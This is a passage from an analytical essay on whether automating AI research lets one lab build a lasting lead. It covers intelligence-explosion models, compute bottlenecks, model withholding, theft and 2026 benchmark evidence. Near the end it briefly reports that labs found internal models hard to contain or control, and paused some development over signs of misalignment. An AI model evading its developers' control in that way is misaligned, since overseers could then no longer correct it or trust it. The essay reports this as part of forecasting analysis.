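The leader in the example covers the fast stretch in 6 months. If the follower has fewer chips and moves only five times as fast as today, it needs 12 months and finishes 9 months behind. If it can copy some of the leader's work and moves 12 times as fast as today, it needs 5 months and finishes 2 months behind. These changes in the lead last after progress slows, unlike the temporary gap in the table.

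The example assumes that the follower is behind because it started later. The outcome could be different for a follower that is behind because it has less compute. By the formula used earlier, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute is one year behind if compute requirements fall tenfold a year. If software progress became ten times as fast and everyone shared the results immediately, that lag would shrink to about five weeks, though the gap in capability would stay the same. But if the leader kept its discoveries secret, the follower would have to rediscover them with a tenth of the compute, and its lag would probably grow.

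A constant lag is therefore only an assumption, and the lag could grow or shrink. Which happens depends on how much faster research becomes and how much of the leader's work reaches the follower.

### A software intelligence explosion

In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI progress accelerates through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) explain it with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought. The chips first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers, then four after the next doubling. But ideas also become harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers than the last.

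| | Papers needed for the first three doublings | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress stays steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the last row, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the problem. The formula would produce infinite progress after eight months, which is impossible because a fixed set of chips can do only a limited amount of computation. Eth and Davidson expect progress to slow eventually but don't know how far away the limits are.

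They summarize the balance with a number called *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, slows if it is below 1, and continues at a steady exponential rate if it is exactly 1.

Unlike *k*, *r* describes the progress of a single lab, but it affects how many doublings behind a given lag in time puts a follower. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days. With *r* at 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. A follower 90 days behind on the same path would be almost two doublings behind when the leader completed its third, but less than one behind when the leader completed its fifth. With *r* at 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The infinite series adds up to only 81 days, so the leader would reach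 whatever limit exists before a follower 90 days behind had automated its research.

### How large is *r*?

Eth and Davidson use Epoch AI's estimates from several fields. The central values range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a kind of logic problem. Image recognition, the closest of these fields to today's AI, has a central estimate of 1.4 and a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

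These figures measure gains in efficiency, so they miss some improvements from later stages of training and some entirely new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each omission could mean the true *r* is up to twice as high, and guess that it lies between about 1 and 4. Their case for a value well above 1 depends heavily on these adjustments, which are much less certain than the measurements.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three fields of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three include values below 1. From the average of the central estimates, the paper calculates that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the ninth would take two weeks, and after about 17 months progress would be more than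 ten times as fast as today.

On that path, the leader's software starts out about 1.6 times as efficient as that of a follower three months behind. By the end of the ninth doubling, it is about 14 times as efficient. With equal numbers of chips, the leader could then do about 14 times as much research as the follower, even though the lag is still three months.

Chan and colleagues give good reasons to doubt the estimates of *r*. Compute grew quickly during the years the estimates cover, so some apparent software progress may have come from more chips. This would make *r* too high for a lab with a fixed stock of chips. The number of people publishing papers is a rough measure of research effort, and nobody has tested these equations on a workforce that grows as fast as an AI workforce could.

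A follow-up from Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. At three years of progress per year, a three-month lag would become a gap of about nine months of progress at today's pace. At ten years per year, it would become the thirty-month gap in the two-lab example, so that example is closer to an extreme case than a typical one.

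Other forecasters are more doubtful. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters gave an 18% chance that six years of progress would soon take only two, also a threefold speed-up, in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. That condition is weaker than full automation, which may explain some of the difference.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

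Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much AI must improve AI research productivity before progress can accelerate without more chips or staff. In their calculation, a 1% rise in research productivity eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, which adds about 0.065 ECI points. Each extra ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15% to produce another full point. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents launched, enough to produce about 0.6 of a point.

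This suggests that AI was speeding up research, but that the acceleration could not yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In a METR note (2026), two of them say that several bottlenecks could make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

A loop that is not yet self-sustaining can also help a leader. At 9%, each extra point brings a further 0.6 of a point, which brings a smaller gain, and so on. If the effect stayed at 9%, one point would eventually become about 2.4. A follower could get the same benefit later, so whether the lead lasts depends again on access to the leader's tools and discoveries.

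### Does research need more chips?

AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If a lab gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might have little to do except wait for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how serious this problem is.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and compute, which measures how easily a lab can replace one with the other. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully, and an intelligence explosion is possible as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, compute caps research effort. An explosion would then require better algorithms to make further improvements so much easier that even a fixed human workforce could start one,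 which they consider fairly implausible.

The study used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. The study estimated how easily compute could replace labour by measuring how strongly labs shifted towards compute as its relative price fell.

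Their two models give opposite answers:

| What research requires | Estimated elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| A certain amount of compute | 2.58 | Extra researchers can easily make up for scarce compute |
| A certain number of experiments near the size of the best models | −0.10 | Extra researchers are useless without more experiments |

The elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second model differs because frontier models keep growing, so experiments near that size keep getting more expensive even as computation gets cheaper.

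The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments nearly constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

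Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms can get around the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. In the second model, this doesn't work because the same algorithms also make the frontier model more powerful for its compute, so the lab can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before. The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Chan and colleagues say researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases, but they consider the overall evidence mixed.

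If compute is the bottleneck, progress depends less on having the best automated researcher than it otherwise would, and more on having the most chips. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were within a factor of two of one another in chips at the end of 2025, so none of them could easily pull far ahead of the other three. Chinese labs have far less compute and could fall further behind.

Training time is another limit. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. If every improvement needed a new three-month run, a follower three months behind would be one generation behind. Labs can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, though it is unclear how far this can go.

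### Lambert's case for friction

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but thinks friction will prevent runaway progress. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

He first argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can improve one score, such as test error, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together and notice when improving one part harms another. He compares the present excitement with AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models that never changed his own research. The comparison is only partly convincing, because AutoML programs searched among options that people had set up, while today's agents can write and run their own experiments.

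Lambert's second argument concerns thousands of agents working at once. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. AI managers might think of the tasks instead, but Lambert expects them to reach the same limit soon. The agents are also so similar that they tend to propose the same solutions.

Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to show how the work that AI can't speed up limits the pace of research overall. If AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous and people still do the other 10% at the old speed, research becomes at most ten times as fast. If AI can take over only 70%, the maximum is 3.3 times. The tenfold speed in the two-lab example therefore requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work, measured by the time it used to take.

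Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit on how much the research's discoveries can improve training. Suppose half the cost of training depends on algorithms that AI can improve and half on algorithms that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the first half, training would only become twice as efficient. They call the result a "growth spurt". A leader that had such a spurt would pull ahead and then stall, and a follower three months behind would reach the same point three months later.

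Lambert also expects people to keep control of the most expensive decisions, since few companies would let AI decide alone how to use billions of dollars of compute. He thinks this slows progress only slightly. Competition could reduce the delay, because a lab that is falling behind has a reason to delegate more decisions to AI.

These frictions reduce the advantage a lag gives the leader, but they don't shorten the lag, because they slow the follower too. Lambert himself thinks two or perhaps three labs are consolidating into an oligopoly that has the best models and the resources to build the next ones. A small group could therefore keep its lead over everyone else without an intelligence explosion.

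### Can a follower use the leader's model?

A fast follower may not have to repeat all of the leader's work. Suppose the leader trains a model that helps build a second, which helps build a third. If the leader then sells access to the third model, a rival can use it to build a fourth without paying to develop the first three.

How much this helps depends on how soon the rival gets access. Take the two labs again, with a lag of *L* months and research that becomes *s* times as fast. If the follower can use an equally good research model *d* months after the leader starts using it, and *d* is no more than *L*, then

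gap = *L* + (*s* − 1) × *d*

With *L* at 3 and *s* at 10:

| Delay before the follower gets the model | Largest gap, in months of today's progress | Lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 month | 12 | 1.2 |
| 2 months | 21 | 2.1 |
| 3 months, by building its own | 30 | 3 |

Immediate access to the leader's model keeps the capability gap from growing and cuts the follower's lag to nine days. Even access after a month prevents more than half of the gap that would otherwise open. These results assume that the follower can afford to use the model as much as the leader does and has enough chips for its experiments.

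The leader can respond by keeping its best models internal. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers and policy experts, found that labs often use new models for research before releasing them, and warns that faster progress could widen the gap between internal and public systems. Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 but released no model of that class to the public until Fable 5 in June (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic's stated reasons included the model's hacking ability, so the delay wasn't simply an attempt to protect a lead. But a two-month delay would leave the follower in the table with most of its disadvantage.

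A lab can also sell a model but limit what customers do with it. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, and Fable 5 came with safeguards that made it less useful for developing frontier models. According to a company document quoted by Willison (2026), the safeguards covered work such as large-scale training systems and AI chip design, and would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when the safeguards were applied. After researchers protested, it made them visible and sent the affected requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but kept the restriction.

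Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was still using its top model for its own frontier research. He argued that anyone who wants to slow self-improvement should let everyone except the leading lab use the best model for this work. Rivals could then catch up while the leader stayed where it was. His proposal would increase turnover more than almost anything else, but no leader has a commercial reason to adopt it.

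The restrictions are probably harder to enforce against a determined rival than an honest customer. The distillation campaigns show that labs will use thousands of false accounts to access a model. Much of AI research is also ordinary programming, which Anthropic says its safeguards don't restrict. A leader could reduce the risk by limiting how much computation any customer can buy, since running thousands of AI researchers would require a lot of it.

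A lab could go further and sell only what its best model produces, such as software or drug designs, while offering customers weaker or more specialized models. Rivals would see what the best model had made but couldn't use the model for their own research.

All three strategies cost the leader revenue, which it may need for chips. Anthropic, for example, has large compute bills and can't easily stop selling its most valuable product. A lab also gains little from withholding a model if a rival will sell something similar within weeks. Secrecy is therefore most attractive to a lab that already has a comfortable lead and plenty of money.

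### The risk of theft

Keeping a model internal doesn't protect it from theft. Someone who copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could use it for AI research without restriction. A thief with as many chips as the leader could start from nearly the same position. A thief with a tenth as many chips could run only a tenth as many copies of the model and would probably start to fall behind again.

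AI may also be making it easier to build on a stolen model, which Amodei thought would be hard. In its investor video, transcribed by Willison, Anthropic says Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. Moving to a new type of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months.

Better AI could also help attackers break in, or help defenders find weaknesses first. If attackers benefit more, leads could shorten as AI improves, contrary to what the constant-lag example assumes. But a single theft might not be enough to catch up for long. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a model stolen three months ago would be behind by what now takes 30 months, unless the thief had used it to keep pace.

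### Which spillovers would survive?

If AI research were automated, employees who change companies would probably spread less knowledge. AI systems don't take jobs at rival labs, and the remaining human staff might understand the latest methods only in outline. What they know would also go out of date sooner.

Published research would still reach everyone, and AI could read and test it quickly. But the leading labs publish little, and the open-weight developers that publish more are behind them. These developers' papers would help other followers more than they would help anyone catch the leader.

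Automated research might help labs catch up faster once they see that a rival's approach works. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. A lab with thousands of automated researchers could test many explanations for a rival's success at once and might need far less time. It would still have to see the product, and the success would have to come from an idea it could recognize.

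Anthropic says in its investor video that it keeps finding "compute multipliers", improvements that get more from the same chips, and that they build on one another. This kind of progress would be harder to reproduce, because a lab with ten separate improvements of 20% would get 6.2 times as much from its chips, while a rival that worked out one of them would gain only 20%. Anthropic was selling shares when it made this claim, and it gave no evidence that other labs weren't finding the same multipliers.

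Lambert complains that similar agents come up with similar ideas, which is wasteful inside one lab. But if the models at different labs are also alike, those labs could make the same discoveries independently. That would keep their research moving in the same direction even if they shared nothing.

Distillation would still work on any model that outsiders can use, so whether rivals can keep using it depends mostly on what the leader decides to sell. Specialist data suppliers might become a less important link between labs, because a lab that can make its own practice environments for training has less need for suppliers that also serve its rivals. Toner and colleagues report that one employee of a frontier lab used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand such environments.

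If AI research were automated, rivals would still share chip suppliers and investors with the leader, so they could raise money and buy better hardware, as xAI and Meta did. But new chips and data centres take years to design and build. If its software improved ten times as fast, the leader could open a large gap long before a rival's new hardware arrived.

The ways of catching up that depend on people would therefore weaken most, and the leader would largely control those that depend on access to models. Parallel discovery, theft and money would be harder for the leader to stop. Those three are a weaker set of forces than Patel relied on, because talent poaching and reverse engineering were among his main explanations for the close race.

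### When would a lead last?

If the follower stays the same amount of time behind, a burst of fast progress widens the gap in capability, but the gap closes again after the burst ends. For the lead to last, the leader also has to gain something that the follower can't get by reaching the same level later.

The leading lab could use its better models to earn more and take a larger share of the world's chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and say it can operate within a single company. New data centres might come too late to matter in a six-month burst, but a rich lab can rent existing ones much sooner. A government could also use a temporary advantage to secure a lasting one. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in hacking.

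A lead would be most likely to last if one lab automated its research several months before any other, kept its best models and methods to itself, prevented theft and had many more chips than its rivals. The first condition looks hard to meet, since OpenAI's average lead since 2024 has been less than two months. American labs come much closer to meeting the last condition against China than against each other. That makes a lasting national lead more plausible than a lasting company lead, as Amodei's original argument also suggested.

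The race would probably stay close if several labs automated their research within weeks of one another and had similar numbers of chips. It would probably also stay close if friction limited the research speed-up to a factor of two or three, or if leaders kept selling their best models soon after building them.

First place could keep changing hands even during an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example of alternating releases, where lab A is always one month ahead, the labs would still alternate in first place in the same order if both progressed ten times as fast. B would take first place by 12.5 ECI points instead of 1.25, and two months later A would retake it by 37.5.

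## Do the events of 2026 show leads beginning to grow?

In October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR reached this estimate after its staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

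The research loop seems to be running. But a lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals do, and a measurement at one lab can't show whether that is happening.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Most of the detailed public figures come from Anthropic:

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | April–June 2026 |
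| Researchers' own estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | 4 times | March 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% | August 2026 |
| Pace of model improvement, compared with before October 2025 | About 2 times | October 2026 |

The first three figures are from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which the company concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. A reader of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out that if engineers spend half their time coding, and every piece of code also needs a fixed amount of planning and checking, even instant coding would only double the code they produce. An eightfold rise means that they now spend much less time planning and checking each line, either because Claude does some of that too or because they write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

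The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 researchers, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic launched in September. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. "Leads" means Claude does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, and in August it did none of the work entirely alone.

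If that 26% took people no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from work that people and Claude share, which makes up most of the rest.

Claude is strongest where someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

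Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models for a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But on 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models improved on that choice only about 20% of the time.

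Epoch AI got a similar result when its researchers tested six public models on 11 tasks from their own work. Mantell and Stewart report that the models fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, so neither leading lab was clearly ahead at this kind of work.

### OpenAI and Google

According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, OpenAI said openly in early 2026 that it envisioned hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated research workforce in about two years.

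OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents was rising rapidly by October, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*. This shows that OpenAI finds the agents worth paying for, but not how much faster its research has become. Spending also understates the growth in the agents' work, because the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same budget would buy about 13 times as much work of the same quality a year later.

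There is less evidence about Google. Senior figures at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement, which Clark reprints, that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This suggests that all three expect the same loop, but it doesn't show how fast any of them is moving.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

A doubling of overall progress would require researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

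1. Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year. If compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three to double the total from two units to four. Cotra puts the required speed-up in methods at about 2.5 to 3 times.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of compute for experiments hasn't sped up, labour has to improve by the square of the gain in methods. For a gain of 2 to 3 times, that is 4 to 9 times.
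3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour gain has to keep growing. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but only weakly confirms the answer, because METR has found such self-reports unreliable and the answer depends heavily on step 2. If experiments matter more than labour, the required gain in labour is even larger.

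A tenfold gain also looks high next to the 26% index. Even if the work Claude leads took people no time, they would have to do everything else more than seven times as fast to reach a tenfold gain. That is possible with agents that run for hours, but it would mean the index misses most of what AI contributes.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress due to AI as a threshold for dangerous acceleration. In August, its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. By November, Anthropic was warning investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

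Academic sceptics had seen such statements as marketing. Scientific American reports that Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complained of a "hype train" when Anthropic published its essay. METR's study is harder to dismiss because it drew on benchmark scores and internal data instead of counts of code. But outsiders can't check all of it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

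That reason matters for whether leads can grow, because Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its rivals would find useful, and it is trying to keep that knowledge from spreading.

### Above the trend

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, more than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A line that starts at o1-mini's score of 137 in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year passes within 3 points of every model that took first place between then and June 2026. The line reaches 167 on 9 November 2026, so by this rough calculation Fable 5.2 was 7 points above the trend, or about six months ahead of it.

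Astra was also ahead of the trend line, which stood at about 165 when OpenAI launched Astra in September. Astra scored 166 at first and 169 by late October. If progress has sped up, it has sped up at both leading labs. Their scores would then pull away from everyone else's, but not necessarily from each other's.

Bogaart and colleagues warn that Fable's score is "just one data point". The index is also least precise at scores this high, because they reflect near-perfect results on many tests.

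### More compute, larger models or different tests?

A lab can beat a trend by training with more compute, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Other uses of chips, such as running more experiments or more agents, remain possible causes because they could also speed up research. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

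A new and larger class of model could also produce a single jump, after which progress would return to its old rate. This was a good explanation of Mythos Preview in April, since the Mythos line is reportedly larger than Anthropic's Opus line. It explains the autumn less well, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169 on the ECI in October, 3 points more than Fable 5.1, which belongs to the Mythos class. Larger models may still have helped indirectly if Anthropic used them to train Opus 5.5.

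The choice of tests matters more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's index but represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. METR's main estimate, which uses the Anthropic index, is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

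When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Or Anthropic may really have sped up more than its rivals.

Even then, the acceleration would not show that leads are self-reinforcing, because Anthropic was behind when it began. OpenAI ranked first on the ECI in October 2025, and Anthropic's best model was still about 4 points behind at the end of that year. By 9 November 2026, Anthropic was 5 points ahead. If the research loop had mainly helped whichever company was ahead, OpenAI should have extended its lead in those months. Instead, Anthropic overtook it with good research tools and close to $10 billion a quarter for compute.

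### Gemini 4 as a test

Google is a good test of whether the two leading labs are pulling ahead of the others, since it has plenty of chips and had the top model as recently as December 2025. The table gives each company's ECI score, using the best models named in Epoch AI's comparisons at the time.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Google's distance from second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
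| Early September | 166 | 164 | 157 | 7 |
| 23 October | 169 | 169 | 166 | 3 |
| 9 November | 169 | 174 | 166 | 3 |
| 26 November | About 174 | About 174 | 166 | About 8 |

Gemini 4 Argon more than halved Google's gap in October, and new models from Anthropic and OpenAI reopened it in November. Google was about as far behind at the end of the period as at the start, so the table shows the usual effect of release dates and no clear growth in the lead. The last figure is too high if any of Google's later Gemini 4 models scores above Argon.

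Google was closer in months than its eight-point gap would imply at the old pace. Eight points would then have taken seven months, but Astra had first scored 166 less than three months earlier.

Google's position on its own release days is stronger evidence of a growing lead. Gemini 3 Pro debuted in first place in November 2025, almost 3 points ahead of OpenAI's best model. Argon debuted 3 points behind the two leaders and never led. If the next major Gemini debuts 6 or 8 points behind, the gap would be hard to explain by timing.

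It still wouldn't prove that the leaders' advantage was the cause. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) had already described Google as behind again, and suggested internal politics and a lack of focus as possible reasons. Google had also lost many researchers. Even so, in October the investor Nathan Benaich still called the frontier a three-lab race in *The State of AI Report 2026*.

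### Models that the public can't use

All these scores are for released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that, from those models alone, one could argue that Mythos brought one jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because when they are included, scores keep rising faster than before.

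The appendix to METR's report lists four unreleased models, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). Anthropic finished the newest, called Model 4, in September or October. It scored 178.6 on Anthropic's index, about 4 points more than Claude Opus 5.5. Model 4 may have been an early version of Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November and beat Opus 5.5 by 5 points on the ECI. If so, Anthropic held it back for only weeks.

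The wait was longer for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's researchers were using by March 2026, at least ten weeks before the public got a model of that class, Fable 5. In between, only selected organizations outside Anthropic could use Mythos Preview, to find security flaws.

This delay may have hidden a change of leader, at least in hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led the public ECI from 23 April until at least 9 June, but on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 165 and GPT-5.5 scored 162.

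From June, the US government also affected which AI models the public could use. An executive order that month called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

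The company Apolo says Claude Fable was among the withdrawn models. By the ordinary count, Fable 5 may have held first place from 9 June until September, including the 19 days when customers couldn't use it.

The labs have slowed themselves down too. Siegler wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had held models back, and that OpenAI had paused development of some models while it looked into signs of misalignment. He also raised less flattering possible reasons for the delays, such as a shortage of compute.

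In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported a larger hidden gap, with both Anthropic and OpenAI holding models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

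The Axios report has no scores or training dates, so we can't tell from it which company is ahead or by how much. A powerful model may also have limited use in research if its owner can't control it. OpenAI gains little speed from a model while the model's development is paused.

### How delays change the lag

The lag between two labs' releases equals the true lag only if both hold their models back for the same time. Otherwise,

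true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay runs from the day a lab has a working model to the day it releases it. If a follower trails the leader's public models by four months, and the leader holds its models back five months longer than the follower does, the true lag is nine months.

| Public lag, in months | Leader's delay | Follower's delay | True lag |
|---|---|---|---|
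| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| −1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

In the last row, the follower releases its model a month before the leader releases an equally good one, even though the follower is really four months behind. Several cases like this in a row would look like turnover. A delay as long as Anthropic's for Mythos Preview could easily hide a lead as small as the usual gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

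A lead could also grow without showing up in public scores. Suppose the public lag stays at four months, but every six months the leader adds a month to the delay between building a model and releasing it, while the follower's delay stays the same. The true lag then grows by two months a year.

Government review matters less for comparisons among American labs, because the same delay applies to all of them. But a 30-day review in the US would make a Chinese lab that releases its models immediately look a month closer to the American labs than it is.

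In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of 25 researchers thought that companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Their reasons included protecting a competitive advantage and, often, scarce compute. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' pay. The main argument against this prediction was that labs need sales to keep their investors.

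The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before any of the delays described here. Since then both predictions have partly come true. Anthropic and OpenAI have held models back, but between September and November 2026 they also rapidly released new leading models.

### What would separate a growing lead from turnover?

Another change of first place would tell us little, because it could happen under either account. These observations would be more useful:

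| What to observe | If leads are growing | If turnover continues | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the top two labs | Rises from one half-year to the next | Stays around 2 points | No sustained rise. The gap was 5 points for about a week in November, then close to zero |
| Which lab speeds up most | The one already ahead | Any lab, including a follower | Anthropic sped up from behind |
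| Google's gap on the day of a major release | Larger each time | Often close to zero | Ahead in November 2025, 3 points behind in October 2026 |
| Time rivals need to match a new top score | Gets longer | Stays at weeks or a few months | OpenAI roughly matched Fable 5.2 in about a week |
| How long each lab holds its models back | The leader's delay grows relative to its rivals' | Delays stay similar | Known for a few Anthropic models, mostly secret elsewhere |
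| Acceleration inside each lab | Greatest at the leader | Similar at all of them | METR has estimated it for Anthropic |

Outsiders have made the first four observations, at least in part. Only Google's release-day gap points towards a growing lead, and that comparison rests on two releases. The quick match to Fable 5.2 is also less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI must have trained GPT-6.2 Astra before Fable 5.2 was released. The match shows that the two labs were working at a similar level, not that OpenAI could copy an advance in a week.

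The last two rows matter most for automated research, and they depend on what the labs disclose. Anthropic has proposed that frontier labs report how much of their research AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. These figures could reveal a growing lead only if OpenAI and Google published comparable ones and all three companies added the date staff first used each new model.
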